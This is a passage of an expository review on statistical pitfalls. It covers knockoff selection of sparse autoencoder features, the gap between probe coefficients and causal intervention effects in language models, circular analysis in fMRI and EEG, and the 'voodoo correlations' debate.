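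2. Put the activations in a matrix X, with a row for each sentence and a column for each feature, subtract the column means and estimate the covariance matrix Σ. Generate the copies as X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + E, where S is a number s times the identity matrix and E is Gaussian noise with covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S. Add the means back.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero.
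4. For each feature, calculate W = |b| − |b̃|, where b is the coefficient of the feature and b̃ that of its copy.
5. Find the smallest t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) is at most q, and report every feature with W ≥ t. (If no feature has W ≥ t, the denominator is 1.)

The formula in step 2 gives the copies the same covariances with one another as the originals have. Each copy also has the same covariance with every other original feature as its own original does. Its covariance with its own original is lower than the feature's variance by s, so a larger s makes the copy easier to tell from the original.

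If the null hypothesis is true for a feature, the regression is equally likely to favor the feature or its copy, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below −t therefore estimates the number of false positives above t. Adding 1 to that number makes the estimate cautious. With q = 0.1, Enkhbayar obtained a threshold of 0.158 and kept 129 features. At most 11 features could have had a W of −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and (1 + 12)/129 is just over 0.1.

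The method avoids p-values but requires knowing the joint distribution of the features. Swapping a feature with its copy must leave that distribution unchanged, but Gaussian copies match only the means and covariances. This would be enough if the activations were Gaussian, but SAE activations are never negative, are usually exactly zero and have a long tail of high values. Enkhbayar acknowledges in the abstract that the guarantee relies on a Gaussian stand-in, but says in the introduction that the approach doesn't assume normality.

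The third-ranked feature in Enkhbayar's results, for example, was active on only 5.2% of inputs. If it were equally strong whenever it was active, a Gaussian variable with the same mean and spread would be below zero about 41% of the time. The actual copies mix Gaussian noise with the original values, so they can resemble the originals more closely than a purely Gaussian variable would. But because of the noise, a copy is almost never exactly zero, while this feature is zero on about 95% of inputs.

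How serious this problem is remains unclear. It may be limited, because logistic regression depends heavily on means and covariances, which the copies match, and because choosing the most active features leaves out many of the sparsest ones. A simulation would help to settle this by keeping the real activations, generating labels from a few known features and counting how many other features the procedure selects. Enkhbayar does not report one. The published result also comes from a single random seed, and new copies could lead to a different selection.

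The method does not support some of Enkhbayar's conclusions. Enkhbayar describes the 75% of features that were not selected as noise or spurious correlations. But if two features carry the same information about sentiment, neither adds anything once the other is known, so the null hypothesis is true for both. Other features may have real effects that were too small to detect. Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative values of W as signs of misleading features, although the method treats them as results of chance.

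Enkhbayar also cites as evidence that the mean W of the selected features was 5.4 times the mean size of W among the rest, and says that a ratio of 2 to 3 usually counts as meaningful. But the features were selected by W, so a gap was certain. Selecting the top quarter of values from pure Gaussian noise gives a ratio of about 2. The regression's 77.4% accuracy is also weak evidence, because Enkhbayar measured it on the same sentences used to fit the regression.

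### From predicting the output to changing it

Even a perfect correction would show only that a feature and a label are correlated. Researchers often also want to use the feature to change what the model does, either by steering (adding some of the feature's direction to the activations) or by ablating the feature.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured how well one predicts the other. They studied four language models, each with an SAE at one layer, on 11 tasks, including naming a country's language, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to evaluate them. The features had to predict the log-probability that the model gave to the correct answer, not a human annotator's label.

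Their main selection method, called FDFI, measures how important a feature is while allowing for correlations between features. They applied Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% within each task, so the selected features had already passed a correction for multiple testing. The team then compared two numbers for each feature. The **probe coefficient** is the slope of a regression across prompts: how much the output rises when the feature's score at the last token is one unit higher. The **attribution** is the effect of an intervention, estimated from the model's gradients:

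attribution = average over prompts of Δ · ∇F

Here Δ is the change the intervention makes to the activations, and ∇F is the gradient of the output with respect to those activations. For steering by one unit, the attribution was typically only about 3% to 5% of the probe coefficient.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median size of attribution relative to probe coefficient | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
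| Ablations where the gradient predicted the right direction | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Ablations where the probe predicted the right direction | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Effect of ablating features chosen by attribution | 0.467 | 0.511 | 2.165 | 0.310 |
| Effect of ablating features chosen by probe coefficient | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.001 |

The last two rows give the average size of the change on held-out prompts, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

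To check the attributions, the team steered the models along the features with the largest probe coefficients. For small steps, the attribution matched the actual change almost exactly and was closer to it than the coefficient in all 380 cases. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times too large. Larger steps are a better test because a gradient should predict the effect of a tiny step well. When the team moved the activations by as much as each feature's maximum activation, the attribution still had the right sign in at least 93% of cases. At five times that distance, it was off by more than half for most of the features selected by FDFI.

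The probe seems to do worse than chance at predicting the direction of an ablation's effect, partly because of how the team counted errors. The probe reads only the last token. If a feature is inactive there, the probe predicts no change, and the team counted that as a wrong direction. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about 30% of the selected features never fired at the last token but had an effect through earlier ones. When the team gave the probe an average over all positions, this problem almost disappeared. The probe still overestimated the effects, typically by a factor of 3 to 18, and predicted the wrong sign for 16% to 54% of features.

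Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between the two numbers has exactly three parts. The first arises because the output can follow a curve, so the slope of a line fitted across different prompts need not match the slope at any one of them. The second arises when something else varies along with the feature. In their simplest example, two coordinates always have the same value and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate has a coefficient of 1, yet changing that coordinate alone doesn't change the output. The third arises in ablation, where the size of the change varies between prompts and may be related to how sensitive the model is on each prompt.

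They also prove that researchers generally can't determine what an intervention will do from data on activations and outputs alone, because it can push the activations in a direction in which they never varied across the prompts. In their evaluation, more than 99.9% of a typical steering change lay outside the observed variation. The figure was that high in large part because they compared groups of at most 11 prompts in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. But researchers who search for features with a few dozen prompts also have far fewer prompts than dimensions.

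The team also compared several scores by choosing up to ten features per task with each and ablating them on held-out prompts. Features chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than features chosen by the difference in mean activation, the usual score in searches like the one for sarcasm, in 24 of the 28, but that advantage was not significant after a Bonferroni correction for the five comparisons. They had larger effects than features chosen by FDFI in 23, and the confidence interval included zero.

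Features chosen for their estimated effect turn out to have larger effects, as expected. The comparison is still useful for steering a model, but a large effect doesn't show that the feature's name is right.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked of the 39 features FDFI had selected for this task changed the probability to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd changed it to 0.403. They state that they chose this example after seeing the overall results, with a rule that required attribution to do better, so it illustrates the gap but adds no evidence for it.

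Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, found a similar gap with features that predict a model's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They started with 81,304 candidates from two Gemma 3 models and removed those that seemed to track prompt format, option order or topic. Further screening left 55 features, which they ablated or amplified on held-out questions.

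Intervening on the selected features in the question or the answer options shifted the model's preference between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for randomly chosen active features. These interventions corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random features. At the last token of the prompt, the selected features had a smaller effect than the random ones (0.154 versus 0.237).

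The team also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting false statements with SAE features. They measured prediction with AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. HalluSAE's features reached 0.775, and sets of 100 active features picked at random reached 0.761.

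## Circular analysis: selecting and testing on the same data

Circular analysis means selecting data that show an effect and then measuring that effect, or a related one, on the same data. Enkhbayar's comparison of W between selected and unselected features is an example. Neuroscientists also call this double dipping or the nonindependence error. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) gives the standard account.

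### How selection turns noise into an effect

Every measurement combines a true effect with noise. Suppose a researcher picks the voxels that respond most strongly to faces compared with houses. Some have a large true difference, some have noise that happened to increase the measured difference, and most have some of each. Averaging the chosen voxels doesn't cancel this noise, because she was more likely to pick voxels whose noise increased the difference.

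For example, suppose that 1,000 voxels have no true effect and that noise gives their measured effects a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 100 highest will average about 1.75. In a new scan, the same 100 voxels will average about 0. Now suppose that the true effects also vary across voxels, with the same standard deviation as the noise. The 100 highest will average about 2.5 in the first scan and about 1.2 in the second, so roughly half of the effect measured in the first scan was noise.

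The distortion usually favours the hypothesis, since researchers tend to select data for the effect they hope to find. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call circularity "the error that beautifies results" and suspect that cleaner-looking results helped circular papers get published. They distinguish it from selective reporting, in which each result is accurate but the researcher shows only some of them. Circular analysis distorts the results themselves, though usually by accident.

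Sorting data can have the same effect as discarding some. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated 500 neurons with random responses to four conditions. They grouped the neurons by the condition with the highest response, then plotted each group's average response to all four conditions. Every group seemed to have a strong and highly significant preference. The highest of four random numbers is, on average, about one standard deviation above the mean, so each group's average was bound to be highest for the condition used to define the group.

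*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a less obvious case. Researchers measure how fast neurons fire before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then split the neurons by their initial firing rate, and the neurons that started low seem to speed up while those that started high seem to slow down. Noise alone would produce this pattern, because a neuron with an unusually low first measurement will probably have a higher second one even if the manipulation does nothing.

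Researchers sometimes describe the error openly in their methods. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* quotes an early study of how the brain responds to symmetry, which reported that "time windows were chosen after inspection of difference waves". The researchers looked at when the two conditions differed and then tested for a difference at those times. The catalogue commends them for saying so, but suggests that researchers more often alternate between plotting and testing for months and lose track of which came first.

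### Decoding from random numbers

Researchers know to test a classifier on data they didn't train it on. With 100 voxels and 100 activity patterns, a linear classifier can almost always separate two conditions perfectly, even if the patterns are random, because it can adjust a weight for every voxel. Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no neuroscience study that had reported accuracy on its own training data. But they argued that choosing voxels is a crude form of training, since it gives each voxel a weight of 1 or 0, and many researchers chose voxels before they split the data.

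To show how much this matters, they reanalysed an experiment in which people looked at pictures of objects. In one task, the participants judged whether each object was animate, and in the other, whether it was pleasant. The question was whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects, reflected the object's category, the task, or both.

The analysis had three steps:

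1. Using all the scanning runs, keep every voxel in the region that differs between any two conditions at p < 0.001, uncorrected.
2. Divide the runs into odd-numbered ones for training and even-numbered ones for testing, and average the activity pattern for each condition in each half.
3. For each pair of conditions, give a test pattern the label of whichever training pattern it correlates with more strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

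Accuracy was above 90% for both category and task. The team then replaced the brain data with random numbers, repeated the analysis and got equivalent results.

The analysis separated the odd and even runs only after using all of them to select voxels. If a voxel with no true effect passes this first step by chance, its difference between two conditions will average about 3.6 standard errors over all the runs. That requires an average difference of about 2.5 standard errors in each half, in the same direction. The first step therefore selects voxels whose noise happened to be similar in the odd and even runs, and the classifier then detects that similarity.

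When the team chose voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for task also fell to chance, but accuracy for category fell to about 75%, which was still significant and in line with an earlier study. Nothing in the original analysis had shown that only one of its two findings was real.

### Why correcting the selection step does not cure it

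That example used an uncorrected threshold to select voxels. A stricter, corrected threshold would make it less likely that a selected voxel has no effect at all, but it wouldn't make the measured effect sizes accurate, because still only voxels with high measurements pass.

The table shows the average measured effect among voxels that pass a one-sided test, assuming normally distributed noise. All effects are in standard errors.

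| True effect | Measured effect if p < 0.001 | Measured effect after Bonferroni correction for 100,000 voxels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

With correction, each voxel in the top row has only a one in two million chance of passing. But a voxel with a true effect of 3 needs more help from noise to pass the stricter threshold, so when it does pass, its effect looks larger. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, by Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, the statistician Thomas Nichols points out that this bias shrinks towards zero as the true effect grows relative to the noise.

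Selecting a whole region causes a similar problem at its edges. A corrected map can show activity somewhere in an area, but noise partly determines which voxels pass the threshold. It pushes some inactive voxels at the edge above the threshold and some active ones below it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe the region as overfitted to the data, just as a classifier's weights can be.

Their second example shows that this can produce false findings even when the region is real and the correction is sound. They simulated a scan of 18,000 voxels at 200 time points, with four conditions (A, B, C and D). A block of 100 voxels in the centre was equally active in A and B and inactive in C and D. They added random noise and smoothed the result.

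They then searched for voxels with more activity in A than in D, using a threshold of p < 0.0001 and a minimum cluster size. They had chosen that size from 1,000 simulations without any effect, to keep the family-wise error rate at 5%. The search found the right region. But when they averaged the signal within it, the region seemed to respond more to A than to B, although its true responses to both were identical.

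Over 100 repetitions, this false difference was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 runs and at the 0.01 level in 9. A valid test would give about 5 and 1, respectively. When the team defined the region with independent data, the distortion disappeared.

Choosing voxels for a large A − D difference favours voxels in which noise raised the response to A. It doesn't favour voxels in which noise raised the response to B, so a comparison of A with B in the chosen voxels is biased towards A. A researcher could easily miss this because the selection didn't compare A with B.

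The distortion was smaller here than in the decoding example, partly because the region had to be a single connected cluster in a smoothed image. This left less freedom to pick voxels with favourable noise. Searches for units in a neural network usually lack this restriction, since the top 1% of units can come from anywhere.

Researchers often combined the two errors. They found a region with an uncorrected threshold, plotted its response in the same data and treated the plot as confirmation. Kriegeskorte and colleagues remark that plotting the response mainly helps people forget about the multiple tests used to find the region. If a researcher picks a voxel because it has p < 0.01 and then repeats the test on the same data, the result will again be p < 0.01.

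### When the same data can be used twice

Selecting and testing on the same data is legitimate if the test result is independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. If there were no effect, a researcher who knew that a voxel had been selected couldn't predict its test result any better than one who didn't. Choosing voxels by anatomy meets this condition, because a voxel's position in the amygdala doesn't depend on the noise in its signal.

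Some selections based on the signal itself also leave the test unbiased. For example, a researcher might select voxels that respond strongly to conditions A and B together (A + B), then test whether they respond more to one than the other (A − B). If each condition has the same number of measurements, noise that raises the sum is as likely to have come from A as from B, so the selection doesn't favour either.

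We can check other cases by writing each contrast as a list of weights, one for each condition. A + B is (1, 1) and A − B is (1, −1). These are orthogonal because multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 1 − 1 = 0. The number of measurements in each condition also matters, though many researchers took orthogonality to be enough.

Let X be the design matrix, which has a row for each measurement and a column for each condition, and let y be the measurements. The usual least-squares estimate of the responses is b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and a contrast with weights c has the value cᵀb. Under the null hypothesis y is pure noise, so every contrast is a weighted sum of noise values, with weights cᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. If the noise values are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, two such sums are independent exactly when their weights are orthogonal. Multiplying the two sets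 of weights together gives the condition

c_selectionᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ c_test = 0.

When each measurement belongs to a single condition, XᵀX is a diagonal matrix containing the number of measurements per condition. We can then check for bias by multiplying the selection and test weights for each condition, dividing by that condition's number of measurements, and adding up the results. In the simulated scan, the selection contrast A − D and the test contrast A − B share only A, so with N measurements of A the sum is 1/N. The test was biased because this sum isn't zero.

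For A + B and A − B, the sum is 1/N_A − 1/N_B, which is zero only if the two conditions have equally many measurements. Suppose there are 90 measurements of A and 10 of B. The average for B is much noisier, so a high A + B probably comes from positive noise in B, and A − B will tend to be negative. The correlation between the two contrasts under the null hypothesis is then −0.8. Among pure-noise voxels, the top 1% on A + B would have an average A − B about 2.1 standard errors below zero.

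Kriegeskorte and colleagues confirmed the effect by simulating 200,000 noise signals and selecting the 1% with the highest A + B. A − B was unbiased when the design was balanced and the noise was independent, but biased when one condition had more measurements than the other.

They also give a more realistic example with pictures of faces, places and objects. A researcher selects voxels that respond to all three, with weights (1, 1, 1), and then compares faces with the average of the other two, with weights (1, −½, −½). The two sets of weights are orthogonal, but if faces appear for as long as places and objects combined, and places and objects appear equally often, the sum is negative. The test is then biased against faces, so circular analysis can also understate a real effect, making a region that prefers faces look less selective than it is.

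Unequal numbers of trials are common. Researchers often group trials by what the participant did, for example into correct and incorrect answers, and can't control how many end up in each group. They also discard trials spoiled by movement.

Correlated noise is another complication, because successive fMRI images resemble each other. If a matrix S describes how independent noise mixes across time, the full condition is

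c_selectionᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ S Sᵀ X (XᵀX)⁻¹ c_test = 0.

In the same simulation, substantial correlation over time biased A − B even with a balanced design. The team expected the bias to be small in most fMRI studies that present conditions in blocks but advised researchers to check.

Selecting voxels with an F-test, which checks whether any of the conditions has an effect, also leads to too many false positives in later tests on the same data. The F-test has no preferred direction, but it removes voxels whose measured effects are close to zero, so the ones that remain have large measured effects in one direction or the other.

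### Pooling trials instead of averaging averages

*Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) presents a simple way to deal with unequal numbers of trials in electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages at many points on the scalp. Researchers average the recordings from many trials and compare conditions at a chosen time and place, such as a peak. The timing of a peak can shift by 200 milliseconds between two similar experiments, so a window fixed in advance may miss it. Choosing the window where the conditions differ most would be circular, so many researchers instead look for the peak in an average over both conditions.

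There are two ways to calculate that average. The usual way is to average each condition separately and then average the two results. The alternative is to pool all the trials and average them once, so that every trial counts equally. The two methods give the same answer only when the conditions have the same number of trials.

The team simulated recordings from 64 sensors with the same underlying signal in both conditions, so any difference was due to noise. Each data set had 100 trials, split between the conditions 10/90, 20/80, 30/70, 40/60 or 50/50. They located the highest peak in the combined average and compared the two conditions there. With the average of averages, the condition with fewer trials had the higher peak, and the gap grew as the split became more uneven. Pooling the trials produced no bias at any split.

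Two tendencies cancel out in the pooled average. The condition with fewer trials has a noisier average and therefore more extreme peaks, but most of the pooled trials come from the other condition, so the chosen peak tends to match a peak in the larger condition's average. In the average of averages, the smaller condition's noisy peaks dominate the choice, so both tendencies bias the result towards that condition.

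The independence condition gives the same result. Pooling corresponds to selection weights of N₁/N and N₂/N, where N is the total number of trials. Against the test weights (1, −1), the sum is

(N₁/N)/N₁ − (N₂/N)/N₂ = 1/N − 1/N = 0.

For the average of averages, the covariance, in units of the noise variance, is 1/(2N₁) − 1/(2N₂), which is zero only when N₁ = N₂. When the trial counts differ, the pooled weights are not orthogonal to (1, −1), but the pooled average and the difference are still independent. Orthogonal weights are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for independence.

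Bowman and colleagues also tried noise that was correlated from one trial to the next and found no additional bias with either method. This seems to conflict with the 2009 simulation, but the two teams used different designs and kinds of correlation. A researcher with strongly correlated trials should probably check the full condition instead of relying on either result.

Using all the data gives more statistical power. In 40 simulated data sets with a real difference between conditions, testing at the peak of the combined average detected the difference in 25, while a standard method that searches the whole recording for clusters and corrects for multiple comparisons detected it in 14. When the team enlarged the search to include frequencies, the figures were 32 and 12. These simulations suited testing at the combined peak, because the two conditions had the same peaks in the same places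 and differed only in strength. If a response is positive in one condition and equally negative in the other, it vanishes from the combined average and the method will miss it.

The guarantee also requires the researcher to decide beforehand what kind of peak to look for and roughly where, and to select by the size of the average rather than by a statistic such as F, which divides by an estimate of the noise. Selecting by such a statistic favours places where the noise estimate happens to be too low, and the later test will use the same estimate.

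### A sequence of decisions

Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed a policy that researchers can follow in order:

1. **Ask whether selection is necessary.** A map of the whole brain, corrected for multiple tests, treats every location alike and may answer the question by itself.
2. **If it is, check independence.** If the researcher can demonstrate that every reported result is independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, she should use all the data for both steps.
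3. **If she can't, split the data.** One part is for selection and the other for the test. The selection can then use any criterion at all, including the effect of interest.
4. **If splitting is not possible, model the selection.** A simulation can estimate how much the selection distorts the result. The team knew of no study that had done this and thought that the methods still had to be developed.
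5. **As a last resort, label the circular results.** The team suggested marking every affected comparison in the figures, so that readers don't draw conclusions from it.

The burden of proof in step 2 is on the researcher. The team advised against asking "How could the selection possibly bias my results?", because a researcher can fail to think of a way even when one exists. They also recommended running the complete analysis on random data, but an analysis that passes this check may still be circular.

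In step 3, the two parts must have independent noise. Splitting a scan into odd and even runs usually works, but splitting it into odd and even images fails because neighbouring images, which share noise, end up in different parts. A researcher can also use cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn and averages the results. They must then repeat the selection each time without the held-out part. Choosing voxels once with all the data and cross-validating only the classifier would repeat the error in the decoding example.

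The main objection to splitting the data is that it leaves less for the test. Kriegeskorte and colleagues reply that researchers must use some data for selection to get a specific hypothesis to test. A researcher who wants more power can relax the significance threshold to 0.1 or 0.2. That also increases false positives, but by a known amount, whereas nobody knows how many a circular analysis adds.

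Experts disagreed about whether two runs from the same people are independent enough. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, Nichols says that only data from different people are sure to be independent in a group study, because each person's peculiarities appear in both runs. Edward Vul, a critic of implausibly high correlations, says it depends on the claim. A researcher needs new people to show that a particular location in the brain responds to something in people generally, but new data from the same people are enough to show that a region located separately in each person has some property. Vul's answer seems right, and it explains why the language localizer could use two runs from each participant.

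### How common the error was

Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined every fMRI paper published in 2008 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Of the 134 papers, 57 (42%) contained at least one circular analysis, not counting supplementary material. Another 20 (15%) gave too little information to tell.

The team did not conclude that the main claims of these papers were wrong. They counted any paper with at least one circular analysis, even if its main claim rested on other evidence. They also could not measure the distortions, many of which may have been small. The most common form seemed to them to be plotting or testing a region's average response in the same data used to define the region, which they considered among the mildest forms. More extreme forms, such as testing a classifier on its training data, seemed rare.

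*Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* presents the views of five researchers, who broadly agreed. Vul guessed that between a third and a half of published fMRI papers contained a slight distortion and thought that extreme cases were uncommon. Nichols thought that circularity often exaggerated effects but caused few false positives, and that uncorrected thresholds were a more widespread source of them. Russell Poldrack had no doubt that some published findings were pure noise, most likely where researchers had combined circular analysis with poor correction.

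Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Vul opposed publishing circular estimates at all, while Nichols would allow them if the researcher labelled them clearly and had detected the effect with a valid test. The harm depends on how readers use the estimates. An exaggerated bar graph does little harm if the study claims only that a region responds to faces, but if someone uses the graph to choose the sample size for the next study, that sample will be too small. Exaggerated correlations between brain activity and personality caused a much bigger argument because people were interested in those results mainly for the size of the effect.

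*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* gives a figure of 56% for "circular analyses of knowledge", which can make a result seem newer or more important than it is. This is a different problem from selecting and testing on the same measurements, so the figure can't be used to show that the latter grew.

*From brain to education through machine learning* (Nakai, Tirou and Prado, 2024) gives better evidence that the original error persisted. It reviewed studies that used brain data to predict reading and mathematical skills, including some that tried to identify people with dyslexia. Of the 30 studies that relied on regions of interest, 15 had selected the regions from the same data set they analysed, which is the same error as in the decoding example from fifteen years earlier. All the studies claimed to make predictions about people whose data had not been used to build the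 model, but if those people's scans helped to select the regions, their data had been used. The review covers one specialized field, so the proportion may be different elsewhere.

The review doesn't measure how much circular selection inflated these results, and small samples could also have inflated them. One study identified dyslexia with 80% accuracy in a group of 49 people but only 59% in a group of 876. Circular selection of regions can't explain the drop, because Nakai and colleagues list this study among those that chose their regions independently.

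## The dispute over "voodoo correlations"

The best-known argument about circular analysis began with a paper by Vul and colleagues, which circulated online as *Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience* before it appeared in print under a milder title. It examined studies that scan a group of people, score each person on a trait or feeling, and look for places in the brain where activity rises with the score. Some of these studies reported remarkably high correlations. In one, 13 people played a game designed to make them feel rejected, and their distress correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. In another, proneness to anxiety correlated at 0.96 with the response of one small region to angry speech.

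The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.96 would mean that this one region accounted for 92% of the variation between people in proneness to anxiety.

### Why the numbers looked too high

Random error in two measures weakens the correlation between them. If the errors are independent, they leave the covariance of the two measures unchanged but make each measure more variable. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so it shrinks:

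observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not error. Researchers usually estimate it by measuring the same people twice and correlating the results. Vul and colleagues thought 0.8 was a generous figure for most personality scales and 0.7 for the signal in a voxel. With those reliabilities, a perfect true correlation would be measured on average as √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75 (the paper gives 0.74), and a true correlation of 0.5 as about 0.37.

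Matthew Lieberman, a co-author of the rejection study, objected that the ceiling depends on each study's measures. He told Lehrer, in *In Defense of the Value of Social Neuroscience*, that his questionnaire was much more reliable than average. Some measures are more reliable than Vul and colleagues assumed. Their paper mentions one memory task with fMRI reliabilities as high as 0.93 and a personality questionnaire with subscales as high as 0.94, which together would raise the ceiling to 0.93.

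Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, added that the formula applies to the whole population, while the correlation in a sample can be higher or lower by chance. They estimated the margin of error at about ±0.4 for 25 people, so a population correlation of 0.7 could easily produce a sample correlation of 0.9. But that approximation is poor for strong correlations. Fisher's transformation, the standard method for them, gives a 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.96 around an observed 0.9 with 25 people, which excludes 0.7. With 12 people, about the size of the studies that produced many of the highest correlations, the interval starts at 0.67 and so includes 0.7.

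Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) accepted in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”* that the only absolute limit on a sample correlation is 1. They acknowledged that their own ceiling was an expected value and that they had described it too casually. A single correlation above it proves little, but they still thought that so many correlations above it needed an explanation.

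### What the survey and the simulation showed

To find one, the team collected 55 articles that reported 274 significant correlations between brain activity and a trait or feeling. The methods sections often didn't make clear how the researchers had calculated these correlations, so the team emailed the authors, and 53 of the 55 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had calculated a correlation across people for every voxel and kept the voxels that passed a threshold. They had then used the same data to report the average or peak correlation in those voxels.

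These studies supplied most of the highest values. Of the 78 correlations above 0.74, 66 came from circular analyses. (This count includes 35 correlations from an exploratory analysis that the team considered irrelevant but Lieberman and his co-authors wanted included.)

The team then simulated 1,000 experiments on pure noise, each with 10 people and 10,000 voxels. In each experiment, they kept every voxel that correlated positively with the trait at p < 0.01, averaged the activity of those voxels, and correlated the average with the same trait.

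If the threshold was one-sided, about 100 voxels would pass in each experiment. With only ten people, a voxel needs a correlation of just over 0.71 to pass, so the selected voxels' correlations would average about 0.78. Averaging the voxels' activity raises the correlation further, because they share the part of their noise that happens to match the trait, while the rest differs from voxel to voxel and largely cancels out. The average of 100 independent voxels would correlate with the trait at above 0.99. Plotting that average against the trait would show points close to a line with no outliers, so such plots don't confirm that the correlation is real.

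Slides from the NIH call this simulation fundamentally misleading because it has 10⁸ independent data points, while a typical smoothed experiment has about 10⁴. But 10⁸ is the total across all 1,000 simulated experiments. Each has 10⁵, which is ten times the typical number. With 10⁴ data points, from ten people and 1,000 independent locations, about ten locations would still pass by chance, and their average would correlate with the trait at about 0.97. Leaving out smoothing makes the simulation less realistic, but the problem remains in smoothed data.

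Selection can also create a difference between groups. Vul and colleagues describe a study in which activity in the insula correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. In the posterior superior temporal sulcus, the correlation was 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The study reported the difference between the sexes as significant at p < 0.001.

The researchers had chosen the insula voxel because it had the highest correlation in men, and the other region because of its correlation in women. This selection inflated the men's correlation in the insula and the women's in the other region, but not the other two correlations. Random data could produce the same pattern, so these figures are not evidence that men and women differ.

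### Whether researchers were making one test or two

The main defence came from Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*. They argued that researchers made only one statistical inference, when they searched the whole brain for correlations that differ from zero. The correlations reported afterwards just described what the search had found. For a given sample size, r and t express the same result, so with 13 people an r of 0.88 is equivalent to a t of 6.1. On this view, researchers included scatterplots only to show that a few unusual people had not produced the result.

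Lieberman compared the search to looking for colleges where students get higher grades in psychology than in sociology. Someone who lists those colleges and describes the gap at each is not claiming that psychology grades are higher everywhere. This is a fair defence of the search, but the gap at the listed colleges would probably be smaller the following year, because chance helped put them on the list.

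The defence also holds only if researchers treated the correlations as mere descriptions, and some clearly did not. In their reply, Vul and colleagues quote a 2005 paper that Lieberman co-authored. It stated that activity in the anterior cingulate accounted for 74% of the variance in how accurately people sensed their own bodies, compared with 16% for a personality questionnaire. Only the 74% figure came from a circular analysis. The paper then suggested that brain measures might explain much more of human behaviour than questionnaires can. In a university press release, another researcher described his circular correlations as "insanely strong".

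### Is the effect real, and how large is it?

In much of the argument, people confused whether the correlation differs from zero with how large it is.

Nichols and Poline concentrated on the first. If researchers correct properly for the number of voxels, most or all of the voxels that pass have a real correlation, so a simulation of pure noise doesn't describe their results. Nichols and Poline considered the reported values legitimate as long as readers understood that these were the highest of many. They noted that geneticists routinely publish plots of uncorrected p-values from hundreds of thousands of tests without misleading one another.

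Vul and colleagues agreed that a properly corrected search can show that a correlation exists, but they doubted that every search was properly corrected. The rejection study used p < 0.005 with a minimum of ten voxels, the rule that found clusters in pure noise almost every time. According to their simulation, it would have needed a minimum of 41. But they had not surveyed how the 55 articles corrected for multiple tests, and in their reply they said that most of the articles did not make this mistake. Their suspicion that a considerable number of the correlations were entirely illusory therefore had much less evidence than their claim that the correlations were inflated.

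Lieberman, Berkman and Wager also ran simulations, which showed that large false correlations become rare as the sample grows. They pointed out that the surveyed studies averaged 18 people, not 10. Vul and colleagues replied that the studies with correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 people, and that none of them had more than 16. Among 10,000 independent voxels of pure noise, the expected number with a correlation of 0.8 or higher is about 27 with 10 people, 9 with 12, 1 with 16 and 0.3 with 18.

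Lieberman also argued that the effects were real because noise should produce correlations in random places, while studies of empathy for pain, fear of pain and social rejection all found correlations in the same part of the anterior cingulate. Vul and colleagues answered that nobody had defined how close two locations must be to count as a replication. They also knew of no study that had replicated the size of one of these correlations in an independently chosen region. Repeated findings in the same place make pure noise less likely, but they can't show that the correlation is as high as 0.88.

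On the second question, nearly everyone agreed that the values were too high. Lindquist and Gelman wrote in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging* that proper correction supports the finding that a voxel has some correlation, but the reported correlation will still be "radically inflated". Lieberman and his co-authors accepted some bias but estimated it at only about 0.12, based on the difference between the circular and independent correlations in the survey.

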